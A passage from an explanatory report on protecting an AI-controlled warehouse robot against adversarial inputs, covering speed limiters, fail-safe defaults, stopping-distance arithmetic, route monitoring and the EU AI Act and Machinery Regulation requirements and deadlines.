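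Microsoft lists slower responses and greater complexity among the drawbacks of extra controls. In the 50 milliseconds between the warehouse robot's pictures, the system must send the image, run every check, choose an action and return the command, which limits how many checks the team can add.

#### Action limits and safe fallback

Papernot discusses another of the 1975 principles, fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses a request unless it has a reason to allow it. For example, a system can withhold a prediction when the model's confidence is low. Papernot notes that an attacker could adapt to the confidence threshold, though with some extra effort. For the robot, a limiter could apply this principle by permitting movement only while the scanner is working, the path is clear and valid commands are arriving. This is safer than a list of forbidden commands, because nobody has to predict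 how the policy will fail.

Suppose the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. From its top speed, it travels 0.2 metres before braking and 1 metre while braking, so it needs 1.2 metres to stop. If the limiter holds it to 1 metre per second, it needs 0.35 metres. An attacker cannot change these distances by altering the camera image, provided the scanner, limiter and brakes work.

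The experimental evidence for action limits is indirect. In Fan and colleagues' corridor task, slower policies were safer under attack than a faster one. But those policies had learned to drive slowly, so the experiment did not test a separate limiter, which would keep working even when an attack misled the policy.

A limiter checks one command at a time, so it does not detect when the robot is going to the wrong place. An attacker could use permitted commands to make the robot deliver boxes to the wrong door, as in Tretschk and colleagues' example of a hijacked delivery vehicle. To detect this, the company could compare the robot's location with its assigned route, using a positioning system that does not rely on the camera.

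The team must also decide what the robot does after an alarm. Stopping is usually safe in an aisle but may not be on a ramp or in front of a fire exit, so the team might need to let the robot drive slowly to a clear space under the scanner's control.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to resist adversarial examples, but as of December 2026 this duty does not yet apply. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must withstand attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

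That phrase matches the broad definition of an adversarial example, since it sets no limit on the size of the change. Both a poster in the aisle and a change of one brightness step could qualify. The article specifies no norm, perturbation budget or test. It requires only that the measures suit the circumstances and the risks, so a written threat model would help a manufacturer explain its choices. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness.

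In 2026, the European Union postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A manufacturer that has put a system on the market by the relevant date can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Retraining a policy might count as such a change.

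Under the same amendment, Article 15 will not apply directly to a warehouse robot that counts as machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will cover high-risk AI that is itself machinery or serves as a safety component in it. The amended definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people, so it could cover the policy as well as the scanner.

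In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to this change on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a worker and never applies the emergency brake, leaving no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They fear the new machinery rules will be weaker than the ones they replace. The amendment requires a consistent level of protection, but nobody can check whether the new rules provide it until the Commission publishes the details.

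In the meantime, manufacturers may use technical standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply with the Machinery Regulation. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the others were still in development. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), had already identified shortcomings in Article 15 and hoped their analysis would help those writing standards and benchmarks. Until those standards exist, a manufacturer has to decide for itself which attackers its robot should withstand and how to test it.
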